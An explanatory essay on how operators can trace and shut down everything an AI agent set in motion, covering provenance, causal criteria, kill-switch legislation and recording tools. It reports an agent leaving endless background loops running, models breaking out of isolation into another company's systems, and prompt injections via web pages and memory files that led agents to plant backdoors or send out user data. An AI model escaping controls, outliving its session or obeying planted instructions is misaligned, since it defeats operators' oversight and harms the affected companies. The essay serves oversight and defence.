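# Tracing everything an AI agent set in motion, in order to shut it down

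## Why stopping an agent does not stop what it started

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or another company's service. Companies use agents to write software, move data and run servers. As it works, an agent leaves behind background programs, scheduled jobs, rented machines, passwords and keys, tasks for other agents, and notes that later sessions load as instructions. Switching off the agent does not switch these off. An operator who wants a full shutdown has to find out what the agent started and then decide which of it should also stop. Computer security has methods for finding these things, which investigators use to work out what an intruder touched on a network. It is much less clear how far those methods can settle what should stop.

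### How an agent acts

On its own, a language model only turns text into probabilities for what comes next, which has no side effects. The software around the model carries out the actions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request such as "run this command". The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text, and the model generates its next call from the updated text.

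If the call is a shell command, the harness has the operating system start a process, which the system counts as one running program on one machine. That process can start others. By default, the process has all the authority of the person who launched the agent. A call to an outside service usually also needs a credential, a password or digital key that permits a program to use an account or service (*The Law of Stop*, 2026).

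Stopping an agent usually means ending one process, the harness. That breaks the agent's loop, so it makes no new tool calls. But it does not necessarily end programs the harness has already launched, and it does not cancel tasks running at other companies. On Linux and similar systems, a background process ordinarily outlives its parent. The system then gives it a new parent, traditionally process number 1, known as init, and the list of running processes no longer shows which process started it.

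### What survives a stop

Li and colleagues had three widely used coding agents start background tasks and then tried to stop the tasks, five times for each product. Claude Code's stop command reported success and deleted the task from its own list, but the process kept running under init. Codex CLI stopped its task by sending Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no command for stopping one. Five runs is not many, but the fault lies in what a task's identifier points to, which is often a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself. This is ordinary code that a vendor can fix.

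A stop can also come too late for work already under way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source agent frameworks. This part of the study used no language models, because the controls belong to the framework. Each test program's only side effect was to add a line to a log, which showed exactly when the effect occurred. When a framework ran tools in separate worker threads, a cancelled run could still add its line after the framework had told the caller that the run was over. Timeouts had the same weakness in several frameworks, though one did not allow a timeout on a tool it could not cancel.

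These are engineered tests. The best evidence of what agents leave behind in everyday use is *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents with access to email, chat and a server. One researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and check whether it went stale. Ash wrote two background scripts, each an endless loop, and announced that setup was complete. Asked what ten such requests would do, it answered, correctly, that the result would be hard to manage or kill later, but it left both scripts running. A second agent, asked to exchange messages with Ash, scheduled a job to check for new ones indefinitely. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study doesn't measure how often this happens, but it shows that a routine request can lead an agent to start a process with no set end.

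Credentials and saved text can persist even when nothing is running. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that before anyone revokes a token (a string of characters that serves as a credential), it may have produced another token or authorised an operation that never checks it again. Li and colleagues found that, in all three products, a note an agent writes to its memory file returns in the model's input in the next session. Deleting the file did not remove the note, because the session transcript held a copy.

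Stopping an agent may also trigger new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that launches a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, which is one reason the order of shutdown steps matters. Lu was writing after July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* recounts. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes slower after-effects, such as the habits, distorted data and lost trust that a withdrawn system leaves in an institution, which no shutdown command could undo.

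### Subagents and the shutdown problem

Well before such agents existed, AI safety researchers wanted shutdown to cover more than the agent's own process. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that stops on command and has no motive to prevent or provoke the command. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) added the requirement that the agent build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. The paper's example is an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Shutdown would fail if it halted the agent but left the machines running.

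They then showed that one proposed solution fails on exactly this point. Write $U_N$ for the agent's ordinary goal and $U_S$ for the goal of shutting down safely. Under utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, the agent pursues $U_N$ if nobody presses the button, and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where $a$ is the action it took beforehand and

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

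The correction $f(a)$ makes the two cases equally attractive, so the agent gains nothing by paying to change the odds of a press. But add $E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a]$ to $f(a)$ and the $U_S$ terms cancel, leaving only $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$. What the machinery does after a press has dropped out of the sum. The agent will therefore not accept any cost in $U_N$, however small, to make its machines stoppable. (Armstrong's own version avoids this particular failure, at the price of an agent that acts as if it had false beliefs.)

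Later work has treated the requirement unevenly. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a toy agent with an extra term in its goal that suppresses the building of an unstoppable subagent, though the agent also acquires a weak incentive to lobby. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the problem more narrowly, setting aside both the preservation of safety measures and the point about subagents as a separate matter. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the public description of how its models should behave, came close to the 2015 wording. It requires an assistant that delegates work to ensure that all subagents and third parties respect stop-work requests.

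All of this concerns what the agent wants, or what its developer has told it to do. Tracing does not rely on the agent's cooperation. That seems the right default because, as *The Law of Stop* argues, instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, so a stop has to rest on controls that the agent cannot alter. But in 2015, Soares and colleagues were unsure what "shut down" should mean for an agent halfway through constructing a building, and a complete list of what the agent started does not settle that. Halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the structure down again would keep parts of the agent running for days.

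### An invented example

In this invented example, a company asks an agent to move a database of reports to a new server. The agent runs as a single process, and P0 refers to both the agent and that process. At 10:20 an operator stops P0.

| Label | What it is | Before the stop | After 10:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | a job | P0 started it; it started P2 and exited | gone |
| P2 | a process | P1 started it | still running |
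| F | a settings file | P0 wrote a setting to it | holds that setting |
| S | a backup service, older than P0 | reread F at 10:12, then wrote to L | still running, with the setting loaded |
| L | a log that 40 programs read | received S's entries | 40 programs go on reading it |
| T | a nightly task | P0 added it to the schedule | due to run tonight |
| V and K | a cloud machine and its new key | P0 created both | V is on, K still works |
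| B | an agent at another company, with a second client | P0 handed it some of the work | working for both clients |
| N | a note in shared memory | P0 saved it | still there |
| C | another agent | had not read N | reads N the next day |

The operator's screen shows one stopped agent. P2 appears in the process list, but with P1 gone, nothing in the list links P2 to P0.

### Three tools

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events, kept so that others can later check what happened. One entry might be "10:12, S opened F for reading." Even a quiet server's trail has a great many entries, most of them unrelated to the agent.

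A provenance graph arranges the same events by how they are connected. Its nodes are things such as processes, files and messages, and its edges show which one started, wrote or read which. The edges from P0 to P1 and from P1 to P2 stay in the graph after P1 exits, so an investigator can still follow them. In a forward trace, the investigator starts at P0 and collects everything reachable by following the edges in time order. In the example, the trace finds P2, and it also goes from P0 to F, then to S, then to L, and on to the 40 programs.

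The investigator should be wary of that second path, because the graph establishes only that S read F and afterwards wrote to L, not that the setting affected what S wrote. Taint tracking examines the data itself. It attaches a label, called a taint, to data from a chosen source and copies the label to whatever a program computes from that data. An investigator who labels the setting in F can check whether the label appears on the lines in L, and so whether the 40 programs took in anything that came from P0.

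### Two ways to get the list wrong

The operator needs a shutdown scope, the set of things to halt, disable or revoke when shutting down the agent. This requires a criterion for what belongs in the scope. Two candidates are "everything P0 created" and "everything P0 affected", which give very different lists in the example. Given a criterion, the scope can omit something that meets it, which is a miss, or include something that does not, which is a false inclusion.

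If the list misses something, work can continue with nobody in charge of it. If P2 is missing, it may go on changing a database that everyone believes is idle. If T is missing, the trouble starts again tonight, after the operator has gone home. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this happens with delegation, when someone terminates a supervising agent and its subagents keep running unseen. A missed item can also do nothing for a long time. An agent's identity may keep its registration and trust relationships after revocation, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls a dormant but persistent threat. K is a threat of this kind, since it does nothing until somebody uses it.

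False inclusions disrupt other people's work. Halting S would leave the company without backups, and halting every program that read L would mean stopping 40 programs because of a connection that may be meaningless. Lu notes that poor records make this worse, because operators who cannot tell which tasks belong to the agent end up interrupting unrelated ones.

Simple rules tend to stop either too much or too little. *VERA* (2026), which deals with withdrawing permissions among agents, notes that cancelling everything downstream can cut off agents that others share, while a rule that stays within one deployer's systems can miss descendants elsewhere. Both errors are possible with B. Zhu and Wang work through almost the same situation, in which a remote worker draws its authority from two independent sources. Deleting the worker destroys valid work for the other source, but if it is left alone,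 a queued message may still take effect under the withdrawn authority. They would let the worker continue only with permission that does not depend on the source that has been shut off. Their argument rests on cases rather than measurement, but the cases are hard to dismiss, and they suggest that B should be neither stopped entirely nor left alone.

The operator has to decide which of these to stop. P2 looks easiest, unless it is halfway through copying the only good version of the reports. V exists only because of P0, but the database may already be on it. T could be a leftover, or it could be the nightly update that the company wanted all along. S was there before P0 and will be needed after it, but it is now running on a setting that P0 chose, and deleting F would not change that until S next reads its settings. At 10:20, nothing has happened to C yet. If N stays where it is, a working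 agent will receive what the stopped agent wrote tomorrow. If the operator deletes N, they may lose the only record of where P0 put the data.

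## Choosing which causal relation to trace

The operator who stopped P0 at 10:20 needs a more precise criterion for what else to stop than "everything P0 created" or "everything P0 affected". Those leave it unclear whether P0 created the process that the scheduler will start tonight, or whether P0 affected a program that only read L. The operator has to decide what relation to the agent puts a thing in the shutdown scope. There are four plausible candidates: the agent or its descendants created the thing, data from the agent reached it, it would not exist or behave as it does without the agent, or it acts on permission that came from the agent. These relations give different lists of things to stop and need different records.

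### Four relations

Descent works like a family tree. The agent's descendants $D$ are the smallest set that contains P0 and satisfies

$$x \in D \text{ and } x \text{ created } y \;\Rightarrow\; y \in D.$$

P2 belongs to $D$ because P0 created P1 and P1 created P2. An operating system can log every process start together with the parent, so a complete log is enough to trace descent among processes on one machine. But an operator who counts only process starts will miss T and V, because the scheduler will start tonight's process and the cloud provider's software built V. "Created" therefore has to cover schedule entries, rented machines and keys as well, and some of the records of these are on other companies' systems. Even then, descent leaves out the setting that S has loaded, since P0 did not create S.

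Information flow follows data instead. Let $I$ be the smallest set of data that contains everything P0 output and satisfies

$$v \in I \text{ and some program computed } w \text{ from } v \;\Rightarrow\; w \in I.$$

A thing is in scope if it holds or uses anything in $I$, so F and S are in scope. Logs of reads and writes can only bound this relation, so L and its 40 readers remain candidates. Taint labels trace it more closely, provided every program on the path copies them correctly. But information flow can leave out the key K, which is a random string generated by the cloud provider. No part of K comes from P0's data, so a label on P0's output would not reach it.

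Counterfactual dependence is closest to what people ordinarily mean by "because of the agent". Let $x$ stand for whether a thing exists and what it does. Then

$$x \text{ depends on P0} \iff x_{\text{actual}} \neq x_{\text{P0 absent}}.$$

The operator cannot tell from the records of a single run what would have happened without P0. The operator can rerun a small, predictable program with P0's input removed, but replaying a language model's decision is harder, since the model may decide differently on the same input. The operator also has to define "P0 absent". If the company had not used an agent, an employee might have moved the database and rented much the same machine, in which case V does not depend on P0. The relation also includes trivial effects. If P0 kept the disk busy and an unrelated job finished three minutes late as a result, the job's finishing time depends on P0, but nobody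 would want to halt the job.

Authority concerns permission. An action $a$ is in scope if a chain of grants leads from P0 to the permission that $a$ used:

$$\text{P0} \to g_1 \to g_2 \to \dots \to g_n \to a.$$

Unlike the other relations, authority attaches to actions rather than to whole programs, which suits B. The scope includes the work B does on P0's permission but not its work for the second client, though an agent with two sources of authority needs a separate rule. Logs of grants could show which permission an action rests on, if each entry identifies the earlier grant it depends on. The account name on a process is a much weaker guide, because P2 runs under the account of the employee who launched P0, and so does everything else that the employee has open. Tracing authority misses S entirely, because S acts on its own long-standing permission, even though it uses P0's setting.

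| Relation | Records that can decide it | Records that only bound it | What it takes in too readily | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | complete logs of everything created, including schedule entries, machines and keys | the current process list | V, which may already hold the database | the setting in S, the work at B, C |
| Information flow | labels that every program copies correctly | logs of reads and writes | all of S, for the sake of one setting | K |
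| Counterfactual dependence | none from a single run; a controlled rerun comes closest | a trace that covers every channel | the job that finished three minutes late | T, if another program would have added it |
| Authority | grant logs that name the earlier grant | account names on processes | P2, even halfway through copying the reports | S, N, C |

The last two columns list faults in the criteria that would remain even if the operator applied them perfectly. No relation gives a list that the operator could act on without editing, so it seems best to combine them. Descent and authority are good starting points because an operator with complete records can determine both. Information flow is better for finding things to inspect or repair, such as F, than for finding things to halt. The counterfactual question takes a lot of work to answer, so it is best kept for the few items that people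 dispute.

### Possible and actual causes

A forward trace does not answer the counterfactual question. To see what it does establish, it helps to go back to 1978, when the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order for events on machines whose clocks may disagree. Event $a$ happens before event $b$, written $a \to b$, in any of these cases:

- $a$ and $b$ occur in the same process and $a$ comes first;
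- $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt;
- a chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$.

Lamport pointed out that $a \to b$ ("$a$ happened before $b$") means only that $a$ could have affected $b$. A forward trace follows the same order, treating a write to a file and a later read of it as the sending and receiving of a message.

This order is most useful for ruling things out. One event can affect another only through some channel. So if the records cover every channel, P0 cannot have affected anything that does not come after one of its own events, and the order gives an upper bound on the agent's effects. For example, S reread F at 10:12, so the lines that S wrote to L earlier cannot reflect P0's setting. Any program that last read L before 10:12 was therefore not affected through this path.

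The condition about channels is hard to meet, however. Lamport's example was a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a second computer. The call connects the two requests, but the system has no record of it and may put them in the wrong order. A connection also goes unrecorded if an employee reads P0's output on a screen and types part of it into another machine. The link between P0 and the job it delayed by using the disk is usually missing too, because few logs record competition for a disk as a message.

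Even if every channel is recorded, the bound contains only candidates. For example, S may ignore the line P0 wrote in F, or P0 may have written the value that was already there.

In *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, Cheney (2010) worked out what a provenance graph needs to support causal claims. The researchers then drafting the Open Provenance Model, a common format for such graphs, described its edges as causal, but the format had no rule for judging whether a graph was right. Cheney proposed reading the graph as a structural causal model, in which each node has a function that computes its value from the values of its parents. An intervention replaces one node's function with a fixed value and recomputes everything downstream. In the stock example, the provenance of a cake, mixing succeeds only if the flour, the eggs and the other ingredients are all present, so an intervention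 that sets the flour to "absent" results in no cake.

The functions matter because without them a record can match what happened but fail to predict what would have happened if a value had been different. Suppose a program computes $Y = X + 1$ and then $Z = 2Y$, starting from $X = 3$. A graph that stores $Y = 4$ and $Z = 8$ as two unconnected facts matches the run. But if $Y$ is changed to 5, the graph still gives $Z = 8$, while the program would give 10. Cheney calls a graph that only matches the run a pointwise approximation. A local approximation also gives the right result for every such intervention on that run, and a global one does so for all other inputs as well. An operator who asks what would have happened without P0 needs a local approximation. An ordinary audit trail improves on the two unconnected facts by linking events, but it lacks the functions.

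Without the functions, it is still possible to follow every link. In Cheney's analysis, this finds all the actual causes but also includes links that are not causes, so the result is safe but "may be very inaccurate". Cleverer rules for following links would not fix this. Cheney cites a proof by Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard, even if every variable is just true or false. No known method is therefore fast on all large cases, whereas the usual link-following rules always run fast.

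Cheney describes these observations as "not deep", since they apply known results to a simple setting without loops, randomness or programs that interact as they run. A real server has all three, which makes the problem even harder. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and an operator can check the definition by hand for one disputed item with a few variables.

### A task that would have existed anyway

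Suppose the company has a configuration tool that checks the schedule every fifteen minutes and adds a nightly update if it finds none. At 10:15 the tool found T, which P0 had already added, and did nothing. Without P0, the tool would have added the task itself, which makes it a backup cause. The existence of a nightly update therefore does not depend on P0, so the counterfactual criterion leaves T out of the shutdown scope even though P0 added it.

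In symbols, let $A = 1$ if P0 adds the task, $R = 1$ if the tool adds it, and $T = 1$ if the schedule contains a nightly update. Then

$$R = 1 - A, \qquad T = \max(A, R).$$

In the actual case, $A = 1$, $R = 0$ and $T = 1$. Setting $A$ to 0 changes $R$ to 1 but leaves $T$ at 1.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by allowing it to hold other parts of the system fixed. On the version that Cheney reproduces, $X = x$ is a cause of $Y = y$ if both are true and there are some other variables $W$, and values for them, such that:

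- with $W$ at those values, changing $X$ can change $Y$;
- with $W$ at those values and $X$ left at $x$, $Y$ remains $y$, even if one also holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values.

A last clause removes anything from $X$ that the result does not need. For the nightly task, take $W$ to be $R$ and hold it at 0, so that the tool never steps in. Setting $A$ to 0 then makes $T$ 0, and leaving $A$ at 1 keeps $T$ at 1. P0's action is therefore an actual cause of the nightly update.

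The repair can count too many things as causes. Suppose F already contained the value that P0 wrote, so F would be the same without P0. The definition still counts P0's write as a cause of F's present setting, because it allows F's earlier contents to be varied, and if they had been different, the write would have changed them. Halpern's 2015 revision allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. It gives the same verdict on T but no longer counts the write as a cause of F's setting, which looks right for a shutdown.

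The operator still has to decide what to do with T. If T is identical to the task the tool would have added, deleting it achieves nothing, because the tool will put it back within fifteen minutes. The result of the plain counterfactual test depends on how the operator describes the task. Without P0, the schedule would still have contained a nightly update, but not one that logs in with K. If T does use K, deleting it is right, because the tool will replace it with a task that uses the company's own key. The test gives this answer without any repair, as long as the operator describes T in enough detail.

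### What an agent's own records can claim

Software that runs agents can at least record the relations separately. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system with one record of which process started which, a second of the labels on data and their sources, and a third of permissions, including who issued each one and how it was passed on. These correspond closely to descent, information flow and authority. If labelled text was in the model's context, the output keeps the label even if the model seems not to have used that text, so the labels give an upper bound on information flow for anything that passes through the model.

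Agent libOS also stores what it calls causal links. These record structural relations, such as which tool call led to which request and which permission allowed it. Zhang explicitly makes no "semantic-causation claim" for them, and contrasts this approach with AttriGuard, which replays a model's decision with altered inputs to find out what prompted it.

Structural records are enough to trace descent and authority. In 33 scripted test tasks, every effect that had definitely occurred had a matching audit record. But the tests covered only effects that pass through Agent libOS, and a program with separate permission to run ordinary executables can act outside it. Also, if a crash interrupts a request to an outside service, Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown. So if P0 had crashed while ordering V, the company's own records could not have shown whether V existed, and somebody would have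 had to ask the cloud provider.

Other tracing tools follow a different relation, the one between a conclusion and the evidence that supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on agent traces and separates this evidence from the events that influenced the conclusion. A false note in memory can cause an action without supporting anything. If N is wrong about where the database is and C acts on it tomorrow, a view of C's run that keeps only supporting evidence may omit the connection, because it discards causal and procedural links. Such a view is fine for checking whether an answer has good sources, but an operator planning a shutdown needs the full graph.

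### What the law would shut down

California's legislators drew a similar line in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It defined a full shutdown as halting the model's training, and halting the model and all its derivatives if the developer controlled them. A derivative was a copy of the model, whether exact, modified, given a limited amount of further training, or combined with other software.

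Under SB 1047, what had to be shut down therefore depended on whether it was a copy of the model and under the developer's control. Suppose P0, B and C in the running example all use one such model, which its developer hosts. A full shutdown would cut off P0, but also B, C and every other customer's agents. P2, T, V and K would be unaffected, because they are a script, a schedule entry, a rented machine and a key, not copies of a model. Stolen copies would also keep running because the developer no longer controls them, even though the bill treated the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as a safety incident.

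The bill considered a model's consequences in its definition of "critical harm". This covered harms such as mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, that a model had "caused or materially enabled". Harm by a model combined with other software did not count unless the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to do the harm. The bill therefore used a causal test to decide what counted as critical harm, and a test of copying and control to decide what to switch off. This division makes sense for a developer, who knows which copies it is running but can see little of what its customers' agents have started.

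The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before the U.S. Congress, relies even more heavily on control. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. The draft on his website, dated ten days earlier, covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Such a company would have to be able to stop its system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and "shut down" the system. The draft doesn't define "shut down", though it would have the Department of Homeland Security publish voluntary standards for doing it. It has no provision on copies of a system that other people run or programs that a system has started.

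In this draft, consequences and conduct are triggers for government action. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order action after, among other things, unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or does $100 million of economic damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, or a system's pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The action must be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data its systems record about their own operation), and the government would have to verify compliance by audit or other forensic review. That would help a later investigation, but the company's telemetry need not cover P2, which runs on a customer's server. Suspending the customer's account, the narrowest measure in the draft, would stop P0 from getting more output from the model but would leave P2 running.

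California has not yet settled on a definition for its new attempt at a kill switch. Newsom revived the idea in a September 2026 executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In the order, he asks experts to consider a shutoff but does not yet require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, starts from the incident instead of the model. It proposes that officials ask where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that mechanism. The mechanism might block one network address or disconnect a whole data centre, and an agent that has escaped its operators may require several mechanisms at once. In the running example, the model's developer can cut off P0 and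 C. Stopping P2 and T requires access to the company's server, V and K have to be disabled through the cloud provider, and only B's owner can tell B to drop P0's share of the work.

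## What has to be recorded before anything goes wrong

An operator can only switch off things they know about, and at 10:20 most of that knowledge has to come from existing records. If P1 started P2 and nothing logged the start, no later analysis can restore the link. Investigators can sometimes guess at a lost event from what it left behind, such as the time F last changed, but that evidence may fit several explanations. So the company has to decide what to record before it launches the agent, and that choice limits which of the four relations it can trace afterwards.

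### Four layers of records

The lowest layer is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program on the company's server must go through the kernel to start a process, open a file or use the network, so a recorder there can log these requests from any program. Above the kernel, the harness can log each tool call and its result. A third set of records holds the language model's input and output, including the user's request and often a stated reason for each step. Other companies hold most of the fourth set, because cloud providers and outside services keep their own logs.

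| Layer | What it can record in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel events on the company's server | P0 starting P1, P1 starting P2, P0 writing to F, S reading F and writing to L, tonight's run of T | why P0 did any of this, what it ordered over encrypted connections, anything that happens on V or at B |
| Tool calls | P0's commands to start P1, change F, add T, order V and K, brief B and save N | P2, what S did with F, later runs of T |
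| Exchanges with the model | the employee's request, the model's stated reasons and, tomorrow, the text of N in C's input | whether a command ran and what it did |
| Cloud and service logs | the creation of V and K, each use of K, the work that B accepted | which agent made a request through the employee's account, what programs on V do |

Suppose P0 started P1 by running a script called migrate.sh. The tool log has one line for this, which records the command and that it succeeded. P2 isn't in the tool log, because the script started it, not the harness. The tool log does show the order for V, but the kernel's records show only an encrypted connection to the cloud provider, and P0 would have made much the same connection to list the company's existing machines.

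*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. In its example, an agent asked to tidy up some code reads a malicious web page and inserts a backdoor instead. The tool log shows that a script ran successfully, and the kernel log shows that a shell wrote to a file. Neither log shows that the agent has stopped doing what the user asked.

For a shutdown, records of effects are more urgent than records of intent, because the operator needs the records of effects to know that P2 exists. Records of intent are useful later, when someone has to decide what to do with T, because the employee's original request may show whether the company wanted a nightly update.

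### Joining intent to effect

AgentSight records both the agent's exchanges with the model and its actions on the system, and links the two. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel checks that each program will finish and will not misuse memory, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs. Some of AgentSight's programs record process starts, file openings and network connections. Others attach to the functions in the harness's encryption library that receive text before encryption and return it after decryption. This lets AgentSight read the exchanges with the model without changing the agent's code.

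With some invented times, the start of P1 would go as follows:

1. At 10:05:00.000, the library decrypts a reply in which the model asks to run migrate.sh. AgentSight stores the text.
2. At 10:05:00.180, P0 starts P1, with migrate.sh among the arguments. AgentSight stores the start, the parent and the arguments.
3. AgentSight compares the two records. P1 descends from P0, it started within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and the file name appears in both. AgentSight links them.
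4. P1 starts P2. AgentSight adds P2 to the tree below P0, even though the model's reply never mentioned it.
5. A second language model reads the joined trace and assesses whether the actions fit the request.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues had an agent build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the attack. Recording slowed the agent by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% on three coding tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. With slowdowns that small, a company could record every session, which it has to do because nobody knows in advance which one will need tracing.

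Of the three signals, the parent links from the kernel are much stronger evidence than timing and shared file names. Those two are circumstantial, because two replies in quick succession might mention the same file. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless say that the three signals together establish causal links definitively.

AgentSight's filter is the bigger limitation for a shutdown. To keep the volume down, it discards events in the kernel unless they come from the agent or its descendants. S is not a descendant of P0, so the audit trail doesn't show that S read F at 10:12. It also won't show tonight's run of T, because the scheduler will start it. The operator therefore can't decide at 10:20 to trace anything other than descent.

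### Labels that outlast a process

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, tackle the problem of T directly. Their recorder also uses eBPF to read the exchanges with the model, but it gives each independent prompt an identifier and keeps this in the kernel as a label. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

- a new process takes its parent's label;
- a labelled process passes its label to any file it writes;
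- a process that opens or runs a labelled file takes the file's label;
- a process that receives data over a labelled connection takes the connection's label.

In the first test, an agent added an hourly job to the system's scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler ran the agent's script, which connected to an attacker. AgentSight cannot link that connection to the agent, because the scheduler does not descend from the agent and an hour is far outside the time window. AgentLoupe's label was still on the script file, so the process that ran the script and its connection also received the label.

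The second test resembles the case of N and C. One session wrote a hostile instruction into AGENTS.md, which the agent loads as instructions, and a later session carried it out. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file. When the second session received its own prompt, AgentLoupe gave it a new label with a pointer to the old one. This kept the connection without merging everything the two sessions did.

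Both cases were staged, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or stop too soon. Both errors seem likely. By the rules above, a scheduler that opens a schedule containing T takes P0's label, and unrelated jobs it starts afterwards could inherit it. But the labels exist only in the memory of one machine's kernel, so they don't reach V or B, and if the server restarts this afternoon, T loses its label unless something has saved it.

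AgentLoupe slowed three similar coding tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, averaged over five runs. With label copying switched off, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and slightly below zero, so most of the slowdown comes from the copying. Differences of a few per cent are noisy here, as the negative figure shows, because an agent may make more calls to the model in one run than in the next. The slowdown seems acceptable for an operator who expects agents to schedule jobs or leave notes for each other.

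### A common vocabulary and a test for gaps

An investigator who wants to combine records from several layers needs a common way to describe them. W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, has three main kinds of node: an entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process or action, and an agent is a person or program that bears responsibility for an activity. PROV's "agent" is therefore much broader than an AI agent. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the standard by making the AI agent a subtype of PROV's agent. Tool runs and calls to the model become activities, while prompts and responses become entities. The order for V might then look like this:

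$$\text{order for V} \xrightarrow{\text{wasGeneratedBy}} \text{tool run} \xrightarrow{\text{wasInformedBy}} \text{model call} \xrightarrow{\text{used}} \text{prompt}$$

PROV's arrows point from a result back to its sources, so a forward trace has to follow them in reverse.

Souza and colleagues applied this to a system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model helps to control a metal 3D printer. Each decision about one layer of the print feeds into the next, so it helps to trace which later results a bad decision affected. But their software records tool runs and model calls only where a programmer has added code to do so. In the running example, P1 would appear as part of a tool run, but P2 would be missing. The vocabulary could describe P2, but the data would have to come from the kernel.

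Agent libOS, Zhang's system that keeps separate records of descent, data and permissions, also works above the kernel. It records each request to an outside service before sending it, then adds the outcome afterwards. If it restarts after a crash and finds no record of a request, that request was never sent. If it finds a record with no outcome, it treats the outcome as unknown until there is proof either way, and a timeout doesn't count as proof.

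Agent libOS also lists the records that each kind of operation must leave, such as the permission, the event and the audit entry. A completeness test compares this list with the records that exist and reports any that are missing. This is useful in an investigation because an operator can follow up gaps they might otherwise never notice.

But programs can act outside Agent libOS, so P2 might leave no incomplete entry. A completeness test covers every action of a given kind only if all such actions pass through the point that records or checks them, a condition called complete mediation. On a single server, the kernel comes closest to meeting this condition for process starts and file openings. Nothing in the example meets it across the server, V and B.

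### Identifiers, clocks and storage

Even with the right recorder in place, a trace can fail because of dull details. Linux identifies each running process by a number and reuses the number after the process exits. Suppose P1 was number 4312, and at 10:18 a colleague opens a text editor that gets the same number. If the trail uses only numbers, it now appears that P0 started the editor and that the editor started P2. An operator who acts on this could close the colleague's document. A safer identifier combines several facts:

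$$\text{id} = (\text{machine},\ \text{boot},\ \text{process number},\ \text{start time}).$$

File paths and network addresses can also be reused. A program may replace F with a new file at the same path, and the cloud provider may give V's network address to another customer once V is gone. The provider's own identifier for V is therefore better to record than the address.

The recorder also has to log each process start as it happens. If P1 runs for only two seconds between listings, a monitor that lists the running processes once a minute will miss it, and the next listing will show process number 1 as P2's parent. The recorder also has to be running before P0 starts. For programs that started before the recorder, such as S, a single listing when the recorder starts gives a baseline, but it cannot identify parents that have already exited.

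Differences between clocks can break the trail once it covers more than one machine. If the company's clock is two seconds ahead of the cloud provider's, P0's order for V may be logged at 10:08:02 and the creation of V at 10:08:01. A trace that follows events in time order will reject this link, because V appears to have been created before P0 ordered it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal for a common log format, would require systems to synchronise their clocks and raise an alert when one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. A request identifier that appears in both logs is better still, because it links the two events without relying on clocks.

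How long to keep records depends on how long what the agent leaves behind can sit unused. If the company deletes its logs after thirty days and somebody uses K on day ninety, the company can no longer connect the key to P0. The links take up much less room than the content. Agent libOS can reduce stored content to a summary, and later to a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data), while keeping the links. Sharif estimates that an agent with 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression, which costs little to store. A full record of kernel events would be far larger.

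Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the records of its own actions. P0 runs with the employee's authority, so it can edit any log the employee can edit. Records should therefore go, as soon as they are created, to a store outside the server that accepts additions but no changes. Sharif recommends that someone other than the agent's operator run this store.

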